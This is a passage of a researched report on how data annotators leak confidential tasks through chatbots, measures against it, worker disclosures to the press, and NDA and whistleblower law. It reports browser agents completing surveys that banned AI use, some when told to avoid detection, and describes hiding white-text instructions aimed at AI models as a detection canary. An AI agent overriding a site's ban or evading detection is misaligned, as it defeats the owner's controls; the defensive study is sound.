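3. If the account's settings allow it, the company may use the conversation to train its models.
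4. A human reviewer may read it, as happens to some ChatGPT conversations.
5. The physician pastes the improved rubric into the vendor's form, and the developer receives text that another company's model has partly written.

The third step depends on terms that companies often revise. In 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off, but it excluded business accounts by default. That year, Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users whether it could train on their conversations. It said it would keep the conversations for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they didn't. Google warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A vendor can't check which settings its annotators use on their own accounts.

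Removing personal details before review does little to protect a developer's own confidential material. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows its contractors anonymised conversations and acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain. A filter for personal details would leave a rubric about ibuprofen intact, because the rubric contains no names or addresses.

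The harm also depends on which company receives the text. If the physician is working for OpenAI and uses ChatGPT, the rubric goes back to the company that ordered it, and the main harm is to the quality of the data. If the client is Google, the rubric goes to a competitor, but the competitor would have to notice it among billions of messages, and a single rubric would have almost no effect on its model. A company that searched its own logs for phrases typical of annotation guidelines could learn much more about its rivals' projects. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

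### What researchers have measured and what they infer

Researchers have measured how many workers use chatbots, but nobody has measured how much confidential material leaks that way. Xu and Malkin came closest, since one of their tests required a participant to copy survey text out of the page. But the test doesn't show which program received the text, and the survey wasn't confidential.

If contributors to Scale's work for Google submitted answers that ChatGPT had written, they had presumably given it at least part of the questions, so some of Google's tasks very probably reached OpenAI's servers. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read them or that its models learned from them. There is also no publicly confirmed case of a competitor obtaining a developer's secret because an annotator used a chatbot.

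The best-known confirmed case of workers pasting secrets into a chatbot comes from another industry. In 2023, Samsung restricted employees' use of such tools after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. Samsung treated the pasting itself as the leak, which was sensible because it couldn't get the text back or find out who had seen it.

Chatbot companies could receive many confidential tasks even if few workers paste them into chatbots. If a project had 1,000 annotators and 9 percent of them each pasted five tasks a week, the companies would receive 4,500 tasks in ten weeks. These would be scattered across many accounts and several companies, so they would be much less useful than the same tasks in one stolen folder. Everyone on the project has the same guidelines, so cutting the number of people who paste them from 90 to 45 would do little to protect them.

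### Rules about data quality and rules about secrecy

Developers have two reasons to stop annotators from using chatbots. They don't want other models' text in their training data, and they don't want their tasks to leave the project. A ban can serve both purposes, but many technical measures serve only one.

| Measure | Keeps chatbot text out of the data | Keeps tasks from leaving |
|---|---|---|
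| Block pasting into the answer box | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Block copying, or show the task as a picture | Slightly | Partly; a screenshot or phone photo still works |
| Run finished answers through a detector | Partly | No |
| Record the screen | Mostly, on that computer | Discourages it, but creates new files to protect |
| Plant marked test items | Only if they affect the answer | No, but they can reveal a leak |
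| Provide an approved chatbot | No; it may bring in more | Yes, for people who use it |

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the fullest test of bans and copying restrictions in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They gave 720 Prolific workers the summarising task under nine sets of conditions. The table shows the share of summaries that their classifier attributed to chatbots.

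| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as a picture | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about chatbots | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Don't use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the use of chatbots by over 40 percent, while a polite hint had almost no effect by itself. The direct request also had a small drawback, since those workers' summaries kept fewer of the important terms from the original. Turning the text into an image would probably be less effective now because chatbots can read images easily.

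Preventing workers from pasting text worked poorly on Mechanical Turk in 2025. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants still used a chatbot, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In 13.7 percent of cases the page recorded no keystrokes, perhaps because participants had disabled the script that blocked pasting. The restriction also removes the best clue that someone used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend allowing people to copy and paste and recording when they do. On a confidential project, that record would help a vendor find out what text had left, but it would be better to stop the text from leaving.

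Copying restrictions matter less when workers use browser agents, AI programs that operate web pages for the user. An agent reads the task from the page, so the text reaches the agent's company without anyone copying it. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents on their surveys. Claude completed the version that blocked pasting in 18 of 30 attempts. It refused all 30 attempts at the version with instructions not to use AI, even when the researchers told it to avoid detection. Perplexity completed 7 of 30 attempts at that version, and Gemini refused every version.

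A plain notice on every task page is therefore worth including, because it may stop some agents as well as some people. Agents have improved a great deal since February, though, and nobody has repeated the test with current ones. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study that used paid annotators, combined a ban on AI use with software that blocked known agents and flagged anyone who copied text, but acknowledges that no set of precautions can rule out AI use completely.

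Threatening to dismiss annotators can also make a leak harder to investigate. The developer needs to know exactly which tasks an annotator pasted and where, and someone who expects to be fired is unlikely to say. Veselovsky and colleagues found nearly certain signs of chatbot use, such as text from ChatGPT's interface, in the work of 31 people. Only 11 of them admitted what they had done, even though this was a research study and not their regular job.

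Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort and mention the locked browsers that some universities use for exams. Neither stops an annotator from photographing the screen with a phone. Recording also costs money and reduces annotators' privacy. It produces a video of every confidential task, so a vendor that stores the videos insecurely risks a much larger leak than the ones recording is meant to prevent.

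Marked test items are better at detecting leaks to online groups than leaks to chatbots. If each annotator's tasks contain a different planted word, a vendor can search public groups for it, but not a chatbot company's private logs. The vendor could also put a unique web address in the task and watch for a visit from a chatbot's servers, though many chatbots would answer without opening the link. Xu and Malkin describe another method, which they did not test, in which researchers hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling any AI model to use a particular phrase. If the phrase appears in an annotator's answer, the vendor learns that a chatbot wrote the answer and that the task was shared outside the page. An annotator who sends the chatbot a screenshot would usually defeat this method without knowing about it.

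An approved chatbot is the most promising measure for keeping tasks confidential, because it gives annotators the help they were looking for elsewhere. The developer can build its own model into the annotation page, or the vendor can buy a business account under terms that forbid training on the conversations. The vendor would have to limit what the chatbot does, or the developer would end up paying experts for text it could have generated itself. For example, the chatbot could explain a guideline or correct a physician's grammar but decline to write the rubric. On a project that compares several companies' models, it should also not help with the ratings, since it may favour answers that resemble its own. No published study has tested whether annotators with such a tool stop using their personal accounts, and some would probably keep using the chatbot they know.

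The Venezuelan labellers only needed someone to tell them what a strange object was. A vendor can run a help channel inside the project, open only to people who already have access to the images, and pay experienced workers to answer quickly. It would also have to pay annotators for the time they spend waiting for a reply, or they would go back to whichever source is fastest. Private groups would survive, because annotators would still want a place to complain about late pay without the vendor reading, but they would have fewer reasons to post the images there.

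## What annotators have told journalists and lawmakers

Annotators have repeatedly spoken to outsiders since 2019, and the public-interest view rests largely on what they said. Most described how a company treated people and revealed little that a competitor could use. But in at least two cases, annotators also gave reporters the private words of the users whose privacy was at stake.

### Voice recordings in 2019

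In July 2019 a contractor who reviewed Dutch-language recordings from Google's voice assistant gave more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Its reporters used details in the recordings to find some of the speakers, who recognised their own voices. About 150 of the recordings had been made by mistake, when nobody had said the words that wake the device. Google said that the reviewer had broken its data security rules and that it would take action. It suspended human review of recordings in the European Union after a German regulator intervened.

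Later that month The Guardian reported on Apple's Siri. Smith (2025) recalls in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that Apple's contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive information and that the company had "no specific procedures to deal with sensitive recordings". Apple suspended the reviews. When it resumed them, it used only recordings from people who had agreed, and only its own employees listened. Hundreds of contractors in Ireland lost their work.

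Facebook's contractors were transcribing users' audio chats without knowing how the company had obtained them. Facebook said the users had opted in, and it paused the transcription.

Apple's response is a good example of publicity changing a company's practice. Kinyua's interview did not include one. Apple's response also shows that workers can lose their jobs because of the reform they asked for, even if the company does not want to punish anyone.

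### Pay, time limits and a letter from Congress

In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had used Sama workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a safety filter. The reporter, Billy Perrigo, drew on interviews, payslips and contracts. According to the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Sama replied that this also had to cover its other costs, including managers and infrastructure. Sama had ended the project early, in 2022, so no one lost that job because of the story.

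The contract price was a commercial secret, since another vendor could have used it to underbid Sama. It was also the most informative number in the story, because it showed how little of OpenAI's money reached the people who read the material.

Ed Stackhouse rated answers from Google's Bard for a vendor called Appen. In May 2023 he warned Congress in a letter that the speed required of raters could make Bard a dangerous product. Appen dismissed him and several colleagues within weeks, and later reinstated them. The group had also campaigned for higher pay and won a raise, so the letter may not have been the reason for the dismissals. Google said that Appen, as the employer, was responsible for their working conditions.

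Stackhouse's complaint needed no confidential document, because a rater can say how many minutes a task allows without revealing the task.

That September, eight members of Congress, including Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Amazon, Inflection AI, Scale AI and IBM. The letter (US Senate, 2023) draws heavily on what workers had already told the press. Its footnotes cite the TIME article, a report about the dismissed raters, and a post by the Google workers' union for the claim that raters may have too little time to judge whether an answer is safe.

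The lawmakers gave the companies four weeks to answer eight sets of questions. They wanted to know:

- how many data workers each company used, and through which contractors;
- whether the companies tested how long a task takes before setting the pay;
- whether a worker who lost an account could appeal to a human;
- what protected consumers' privacy when their data went to these workers.

In their letter, the eight lawmakers also asked for copies of the documents used to train workers. A developer could have supplied these without letting its competitors read them, so a lawmaker's office is a safer place than a newspaper to send documents that contain secrets. But the letter couldn't compel an answer, and two years later Amazon, Google and Meta were still declining to name the annotation services they used.

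Workers in Nairobi then appealed to President Biden. *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024), published by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, has 97 signatories who labelled data or moderated content for companies such as Facebook, Scale AI and OpenAI. They describe watching murder and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day. They also say Remotasks, Scale's platform, left Kenya overnight in March 2024 while still owing its workers significant sums. They ask Biden to make American companies answerable in American courts for what they do abroad.

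Of the letter's 97 signatories, 25 stayed anonymous. They were apparently afraid to put their names to a complaint about wages and trauma, even though it contains no guidelines, prompts or user data. Fear of losing future work and fear of an NDA would explain this equally well.

### Personal details in chats with Meta's AI

In August 2025, four contractors told Business Insider what they had seen while reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots. They had worked through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr. According to Smith's summary of their account, users gave the chatbots their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users talked to the chatbots as if to a friend or lover, and sent them selfies and explicit photographs.

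The four told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other Silicon Valley companies. This was their most useful claim, since only someone who has worked for several developers can make that comparison, and gig workers often have. It is still the impression of four people, unsupported by counts, and projects with different purposes may need different amounts of personal data.

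Meta partly confirmed the story. A spokesperson said the company deliberately limits what personal information contractors see and has rules for handling any they do see, but that contractors may see certain personal information, in line with Meta's published privacy policies, on projects that teach the AI to personalise its answers. Meta announced no change. It warned that it would act against any "unauthorized sharing or misuse of personal information", which covers a contractor who sells a user's phone number and could also cover one who shows a reporter that the number was in the data.

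### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses can record what the wearer sees. In late February 2026 the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with Kenyan journalists, reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were labelling this footage to train Meta's AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*, the workers described footage of people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. Nobody had anonymised the footage, so faces were visible. The workers couldn't flag clips they thought had been recorded without consent, and they could lose their jobs for refusing the work.

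Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025. In its privacy policy, Meta said that its AI systems could process footage from users who agreed to share data for AI training, but it said little about people watching that footage. A buyer who agreed to "processing" could reasonably have thought a computer would do it. The people around the buyer had not agreed to anything. They had the strongest claim to know that a stranger in another country may watch the recording, but they had no contract with Meta through which to find out, and a small light shows them only that the camera is on.

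Within weeks, the UK Information Commissioner's Office called the report "concerning" and asked Meta how it handles the footage, and Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation. In the United States, the Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action accusing Meta of false advertising for marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you".

Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared. On April 16 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, most of whom had worked on the project, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Their jobs ended six days later. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to preserve the jobs and would offer counselling and help with the transition.

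The two companies and the workers' representatives disagree about the reason:

- Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but would not say which ones or when it had reached that conclusion.
- Sama said that it was surprised, and that nobody had told it of any failure.
- Naftali Wambalo, co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said Meta was retaliating against workers for speaking out, and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy".

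Meta's explanation and Wambalo's could describe the same decision. If Meta expects its vendors to keep projects confidential, a vendor whose employees talk to two newspapers has failed to meet its standards, and ending the contract for that reason is what Wambalo calls retaliation. The timing supports him, as does the fact that Meta hasn't given details, since a company with records of a vendor missing quality targets would normally mention them. But The Next Web notes that Meta hasn't responded to his allegation, and Sama had a commercial interest in denying that its work was poor. Meta may also have wanted to leave a project that had led to scrutiny from two regulators and a lawsuit, without caring much who had talked.

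Whatever the motive, ending the contract did not help the people in the footage. Meta still needs labelled video to train the glasses' AI, and another vendor's workers would see the same bedrooms. Sama lost one of its most prominent clients and announced seven months later that it was closing.

### Project Lily

The reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily had more evidence to share than the workers in Nairobi. Besides their accounts, Cox had the instruction guides, the rating system, Slack channels and real prompts. His September 14 report describes three stages of work. A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a ChatGPT user wrote, which may be a whole conversation. The reviewer then summarises what the user seems to want, and finally rates and criticises several possible replies.

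Tech Times UK relays that reviewers check ChatGPT's replies for flattery, condescension, emojis and what the guidelines call "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but not to claim personal experiences, as in "as a chef, I like to...". The reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts, so a reply about ibuprofen that leaves out the warning could presumably still earn a good mark for its tone, though other teams may check accuracy. One reviewer said the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another. The job paid more than $50 an hour, so financial hardship is unlikely to be why someone disclosed these details.

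The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but above the prompt it sometimes shows a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include earlier requests, personal circumstances and where the person may live. If the user who asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets also runs a bakery in a small town, and the summary mentions the bakery and the town, a reviewer who lives nearby might be able to identify the user. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

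OpenAI said the model that removes personal information before review is a version of its Privacy Filter. The company warns in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and does worse on short texts. The guide tells reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information. This is better than what the Sama workers had, but reviewers can escalate a task only after they have read the information.

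Even a good filter would miss a fair number of identifying details at this scale. Suppose 300 reviewers each read 40 conversations a day, one conversation in ten contains an identifying detail, and the filter misses 2 percent of those details. Together, the reviewers would see 24 of them a day, or about 6,000 in a working year of 250 days. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the project's size or the filter's error rate on it.

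On the same assumptions, the reviewers would read three million conversations a year. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The estimate makes the alleged figure plausible for a project with hundreds of reviewers, but the plaintiffs still have to prove it and show that OpenAI misled them.

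### Whether ChatGPT users had already agreed

OpenAI had told its users part of this. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, it says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. On its help page about consumer data, it says that it shares content with "trusted service providers" under strict confidentiality obligations, and only the content they need. According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI's policy also lets a limited number of authorised personnel and service providers access content to improve the models.

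A careful reader could have inferred from this that a person might read a chat. It would have been much harder to guess that hundreds of contractors read chats full-time, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier chats. The person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic said it also uses human review for people who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google includes a line in Gemini saying that humans review some saved chats, and OpenAI could do the same in its own product.

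OpenAI's own words make the omission harder to defend. When The New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case, OpenAI objected that it treats this data "as among the most sensitive information in your digital life". Giving chats to contractors who have promised confidentiality is different from giving them to an opponent in a lawsuit, but both recipients are strangers to the user.

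European law may require more. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting people's data must tell them at the time who will receive it. The duty applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone, so removing usernames wouldn't excuse OpenAI from it. But the case concerned an EU agency for failing banks, and OpenAI could argue that "service providers" already describes the recipients. The ruling didn't settle whether OpenAI must also say that those providers employ people to read the chats.

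The report gave users who disliked the idea of human reviewers a reason to use an opt-out they might previously have ignored because they assumed only software was learning from them.

### Trade secrets and private data

The table compares what the workers passed on. Its third column is a judgment about value, based on what such material is normally worth.

| Disclosure | What workers passed on | Use to a competitor | Did reporters receive users' private data? |
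|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant, 2019 | More than 1,000 voice recordings | Almost none | Yes |
| Sama's work for OpenAI, 2023 | Contracts, payslips, accounts of the work | Some, to a rival vendor | No sign of it |
| Stackhouse's letter, 2023 | An account of time limits | None | No |
| Nairobi workers' letter, 2024 | An account of conditions, clients' names | Almost none | No |
| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Accounts of what users shared | Almost none | Unclear |
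| Meta's glasses, 2026 | Accounts of the footage | Almost none | No sign of it |
| Project Lily, 2026 | Guides, rating system, Slack channels, real prompts | A little | Yes |

Only the Lily documents come close to the kind of trade secret developers worry about leaking. They show which habits OpenAI is trying to train out of ChatGPT and how it scores replies. But a competitor can see the flattery and emojis by using ChatGPT, OpenAI has published general rules for its models' behaviour, and Cox printed only short extracts from the guides. In security terms, these disclosures are minor compared with the theft at Mercor, and none is known to have helped a rival.

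Annotators who go to the press or to Congress mostly reveal how companies behave, because reporters look for misconduct and a worker who wanted to sell rubrics to a competitor wouldn't contact a reporter. These cases are therefore a biased sample, and they can't show how often other annotators secretly sell confidential information.

A more serious objection to some of these disclosures is that they exposed users' private data. VRT proved that Google's recordings could identify people by tracking down some of those recorded. This was persuasive, but it meant that reporters visited people because of things they had said at home. Those people had not agreed to this, or to Google's reviewers listening to them. Cox quoted no prompts, but he still read conversations that their writers thought were private.

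He might have managed with less material. The guide's rule about escalating personal information is enough to show that reviewers come across it, and OpenAI admitted that the filter lets some through. But the real prompts showed him that users were asking for secrecy, and OpenAI might have been slower to admit anything to a reporter who had seen only a manual. A worker could black out identifying details in a chat before sharing it, or show a reporter the screen without giving them a copy. Sama's workers apparently convinced two newspapers by describing what they saw, but there were enough of them to confirm one another's accounts. A single reviewer without documents would have had a much harder time.

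### What it cost the workers

Companies seldom know which anonymous worker spoke. In the Nairobi case, more than a thousand people lost their jobs after a much smaller number had talked. Even if Meta did not intend to punish anyone, an annotator thinking about calling a reporter now has to consider colleagues' wages as well as the NDA. A developer's direct employees rarely have to worry about their colleagues' jobs in this way, because a developer can't dismiss its own staff as easily as it can cancel a vendor's contract.

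Workers' visibility may have affected whether they got their jobs back. Appen's raters, who had campaigned openly with a union's support, got theirs back, while Sama's employees, who had Wambalo to speak for them, did not. Two cases prove little, especially since the raters' union was in the United States and Appen still had work for them.

No one has publicly reported that OpenAI punished anyone for talking to Cox. But several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs that same month, reportedly for using AI tools in their work. A reviewer who had both used a chatbot and spoken to a reporter would find it very hard to prove which was the reason.

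## How far nondisclosure agreements reach

Most of the annotators who spoke to outsiders had presumably signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn on the job. These agreements often cover much more than trade secrets. The law overrides parts of them, but how much depends on where the annotator lives, whether they are an employee or a freelancer, and whether they talk to an official or a reporter. Some workers can't check what they agreed to because the vendor never gave them a copy.

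### What the agreements cover

Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* is one of the few full contracts that anyone can read. It makes everything an annotator sees on Claru's platform confidential, including guidelines, training materials, client information and other annotators' work. It also covers "project details", which elsewhere in the agreement include the payment terms, so an annotator apparently can't tell anyone what a task pays. The duty of confidentiality lasts until five years after the agreement ends.

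Annotators also agree not to:

- try to find out who the client is;
- use what they have learned to advise anyone else on labelling data;
- mention Claru or the subject of the agreement in an interview without written approval;
- encourage other annotators to do less work for Claru, during the agreement and for a year afterwards.

Read literally, the last promise rules out organising a strike. Claru's clients can enforce the rules about their own data directly, so a developer could sue an annotator even though the annotator had promised not to find out the developer's name. If an annotator's breach leads someone to sue Claru, the annotator has to cover Claru's losses and legal costs, with no upper limit. Claru's liability to the annotator is limited to what it paid them for the project.

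HumanSignal, which also runs an annotation platform, requires contractors to keep project material in the "strictest confidence" under its *Contractor Terms of Use*, and the confidentiality clause has no end date. But contractors may contact government agencies and give them documents without telling the company. They may also share information about their pay. A contractor could easily miss these exceptions, because the short summary on the company's support page, *Conduct & confidentiality*, just tells them not to share task content, client names or "any project details outside the platform".

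Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* allow contractors to name Mercor on LinkedIn, describe projects in general terms and review the company on public sites. Contractors can't name a client, post screenshots or repeat questions that other people on the project asked.

Sama's NDAs were harder to obtain. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former content moderators use the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to request the personal data that Sama and another outsourcing firm, Teleperformance, held about them. Both firms first replied that Kenyan law applied, but they handed over part of the material after the moderators pointed to the firms' European operations. Two of the moderators, both from Sama, received NDAs that the company had not given them when it hired them.

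Sama's contracts with two moderators defined confidential information to include facts about employees and anything related to the company's operations, which would cover working hours and performance targets. The duty of confidentiality lasted five years after the job ended, and Sama could ask a court to order a former worker to keep quiet. One moderator's copy at first lacked the page with clauses 4 to 11, which included the five-year term and Sama's right to seek court orders. Sama also hired annotators, who may have signed similar terms, but the moderators' contracts don't prove that they did.

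### Workers who declined to talk

The best-known evidence that NDAs frighten workers comes from *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights group Equidem. Its researchers interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. According to a summary in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, the interviews took place between August and October 2024. They included 42 people at firms working for Meta, 24 at firms working for ByteDance and 17 at firms working for OpenAI.

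*How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 68 of the 110 workers Equidem approached in Kenya refused to speak, as did 75 of 105 in Colombia, or about two thirds overall. When Equidem asked organisers and union leaders why, they blamed NDAs. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association described workers who arrived "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". One young Kenyan labeller who did talk said his NDA kept him from telling even his family about the work.

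Workers did refuse interviews, but the explanation that NDAs were the reason comes second-hand from organisers, and the Data Labelers Association is campaigning against what 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* calls "draconian" NDAs. People also turn down interviews for other reasons, such as lack of time or distrust of strangers, and the published figures include no comparison with workers who hadn't signed an NDA.

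Fear of losing their jobs could also explain why workers stay silent. Tighanimine and colleagues found that Sama renewed one moderator's contract for a single week, and another moderator told them that anyone who raised concerns risked termination. If short contracts are the main cause, rewriting the NDAs would change little. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling a randomly chosen half of the workers they approach what their NDA lets them say, then checking whether more of that half agree to talk.

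### United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, 29 U.S.C. 157, gives American employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, which includes discussing those conditions and their pay with colleagues, a union or a reporter. Section 8(a)(1), 29 U.S.C. 158(a)(1), forbids employers from interfering with this right, and an NDA can't remove it.

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't help most people who annotate through online platforms, because section 2(3), 29 U.S.C. 152(3), excludes independent contractors. A company can't make someone a contractor just by calling them one, since officials look at how much control it has over the work. An annotator at Claru could point out that the company may record their screen and require them to take training. But they would have to show that they are an employee before they could challenge the NDA under the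 act.

Even for employees, the act covers only matters that affect them as a group of workers. It probably protects an employee who tells a reporter that the whole team gets two minutes to check each medical answer, but probably not one who, out of concern for users, reveals that their names are visible.

A separate rule, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, also protects freelancers. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section doesn't mention foreign regulators or reporters, and it doesn't protect someone who accessed files illegally to get the evidence. It also covers only trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, although American courts are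 often reluctant to enforce a contract that would conceal a crime.

Companies have to mention this immunity in any agreement about confidential information with an employee or contractor. A company that leaves it out loses only the right to recover punitive damages and legal fees from that worker if it sues under the federal trade secret law. HumanSignal includes the notice, but Claru doesn't. Claru's annotators may talk to their own lawyers and, after warning Claru, may reveal information when a court compels them. The agreement has no exception for voluntarily calling a regulator, so an annotator who read it carefully would conclude that doing so was a breach, even though the immunity applies whether or not Claru mentions it.

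A worker may also have to argue for the immunity in court. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case in which a dismissed manager sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer responded with a trade secret claim because she had given company material to her lawyer. The judge applied the immunity, but by then she also faced the cost of defending against the employer's claim.

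An employer that can't sue a worker over a disclosure may still be able to fire them. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, also protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Section 1107 of the code limits this protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

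Neither law covers contractors, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, even though developers often hire contractors to attack their models and test their safety. Suppose a freelance red-teamer finds that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer ignores the warning. An employee on the developer's safety team would have legal protection for reporting this to the state's attorney general, but the freelancer who found the problem would not. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

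The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with senators from both parties in May 2025, would close most of this gap. It covers current and former independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without having to show that 50 people might be hurt. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and supervisors, but doesn't list journalists. A worker who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

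The bill also protects people who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would cover an annotator who reported that a vendor's shared login gave access to an unreleased model, but it might not cover one who reported a publicly accessible folder of guidelines, because guidelines describe how to rate a model's answers and aren't the technology itself. This protection is useful to developers worried about leaks because annotators are well placed to notice such lapses and currently have little reason to risk reporting them.

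Twenty-two groups have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed it in committee in July 2026. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### European Union

European law protects freelancers and subcontractors' staff much better. Article 4 of the Whistleblower Directive (EU 2019/1937) covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. Under Article 21, a person doesn't violate an NDA by reporting a breach in the way the directive prescribes, if they reasonably think the disclosure is necessary. Article 24 stops companies from using a contract to remove these rights.

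The directive applies to listed areas of EU law, including privacy, consumer protection and product safety. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from August 2, 2026. Low pay isn't on the list, so an annotator whose only complaint is about wages has to rely on national labour law.

The directive can protect someone who goes to a reporter, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill does. Under Article 15, a worker normally has to report to an authority first and give it time to act, usually three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would retaliate or do nothing useful.

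These rights may be hard to use in practice. In an article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the sociologist Antonio Casilli described European content moderators' contracts as "NDAs disguised as work contracts". Many of the moderators are migrants. If a worker's visa depends on the job, compensation after a dismissal may come too late to be much use.

### Kenya

Several Kenyan laws give employees some protection. Section 46 of the Employment Act, 2007, makes it unfair to dismiss someone for bringing a complaint or legal proceedings against their employer, unless the complaint is irresponsible and baseless. Section 49 limits compensation to 12 months' pay. The two Sama moderators earned 60,000 shillings a month with their allowance, so either could have received at most 720,000 shillings, or about $5,500. A vendor may not need to dismiss anyone if it can let a short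 contract expire.

Section 16 of the Access to Information Act, 2016, is broader. It forbids penalising a person, in a job or under a contract, for revealing confidential information in the public interest, and it counts a report to law enforcement or an appropriate public body as being in the public interest. Most of the act is about access to official records, so a private vendor would probably argue that the section wasn't meant to cover its NDAs.

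Kenyan lawmakers have also proposed a general whistleblower law several times, including in a 2024 bill. How much such a law would help annotators depends largely on whether it covers private outsourcing firms and people on short or informal contracts. A law aimed mainly at corruption in government would do little for them.

### The same disclosure by three workers

Three hypothetical reviewers read chatbot conversations for the same developer, which tells its users that it removes their names before anyone reads what they wrote. All three keep seeing full names beside questions such as whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. One is a vendor's employee in California, another is a freelancer in California, and the third works for a subcontractor in Nairobi. Each describes the problem to a regulator in their own country and later to a reporter, without copying any conversations.

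| Worker | Telling the regulator | Telling the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in California | Immune from trade secret claims; the employer may not retaliate | Little protection, except for what concerns the team's own working conditions |
| Freelancer in California | Immune from trade secret claims; the vendor can still end the work | Almost none |
| Subcontractor's employee in Nairobi | Kenyan law forbids punishment | Possible protection, if a court accepts that the disclosure was in the public interest |

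The employee in California is in the best position to report to the regulator. Describing what she saw is safer than handing over the guidelines, because an exception in Section 1102.5 lets employers act against people who reveal trade secrets.

The freelancer faces no trade secret claim for the same report, but could lose the work. Under terms like Claru's, the vendor could end the agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it decided that the report was a breach. Grassley's bill would give the freelancer a claim if the developer's false promise to users broke federal law, but it would change nothing in the last column.

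On paper, the worker in Nairobi may have a stronger defence for talking to a reporter than either Californian, because section 16 doesn't limit public-interest disclosures to officials. If some of the users live in the EU, he could also complain to a European data protection authority. The directive covers subcontractors' staff and doesn't say they have to work in Europe. But a European court would have great trouble making a Nairobi firm give him his job back.

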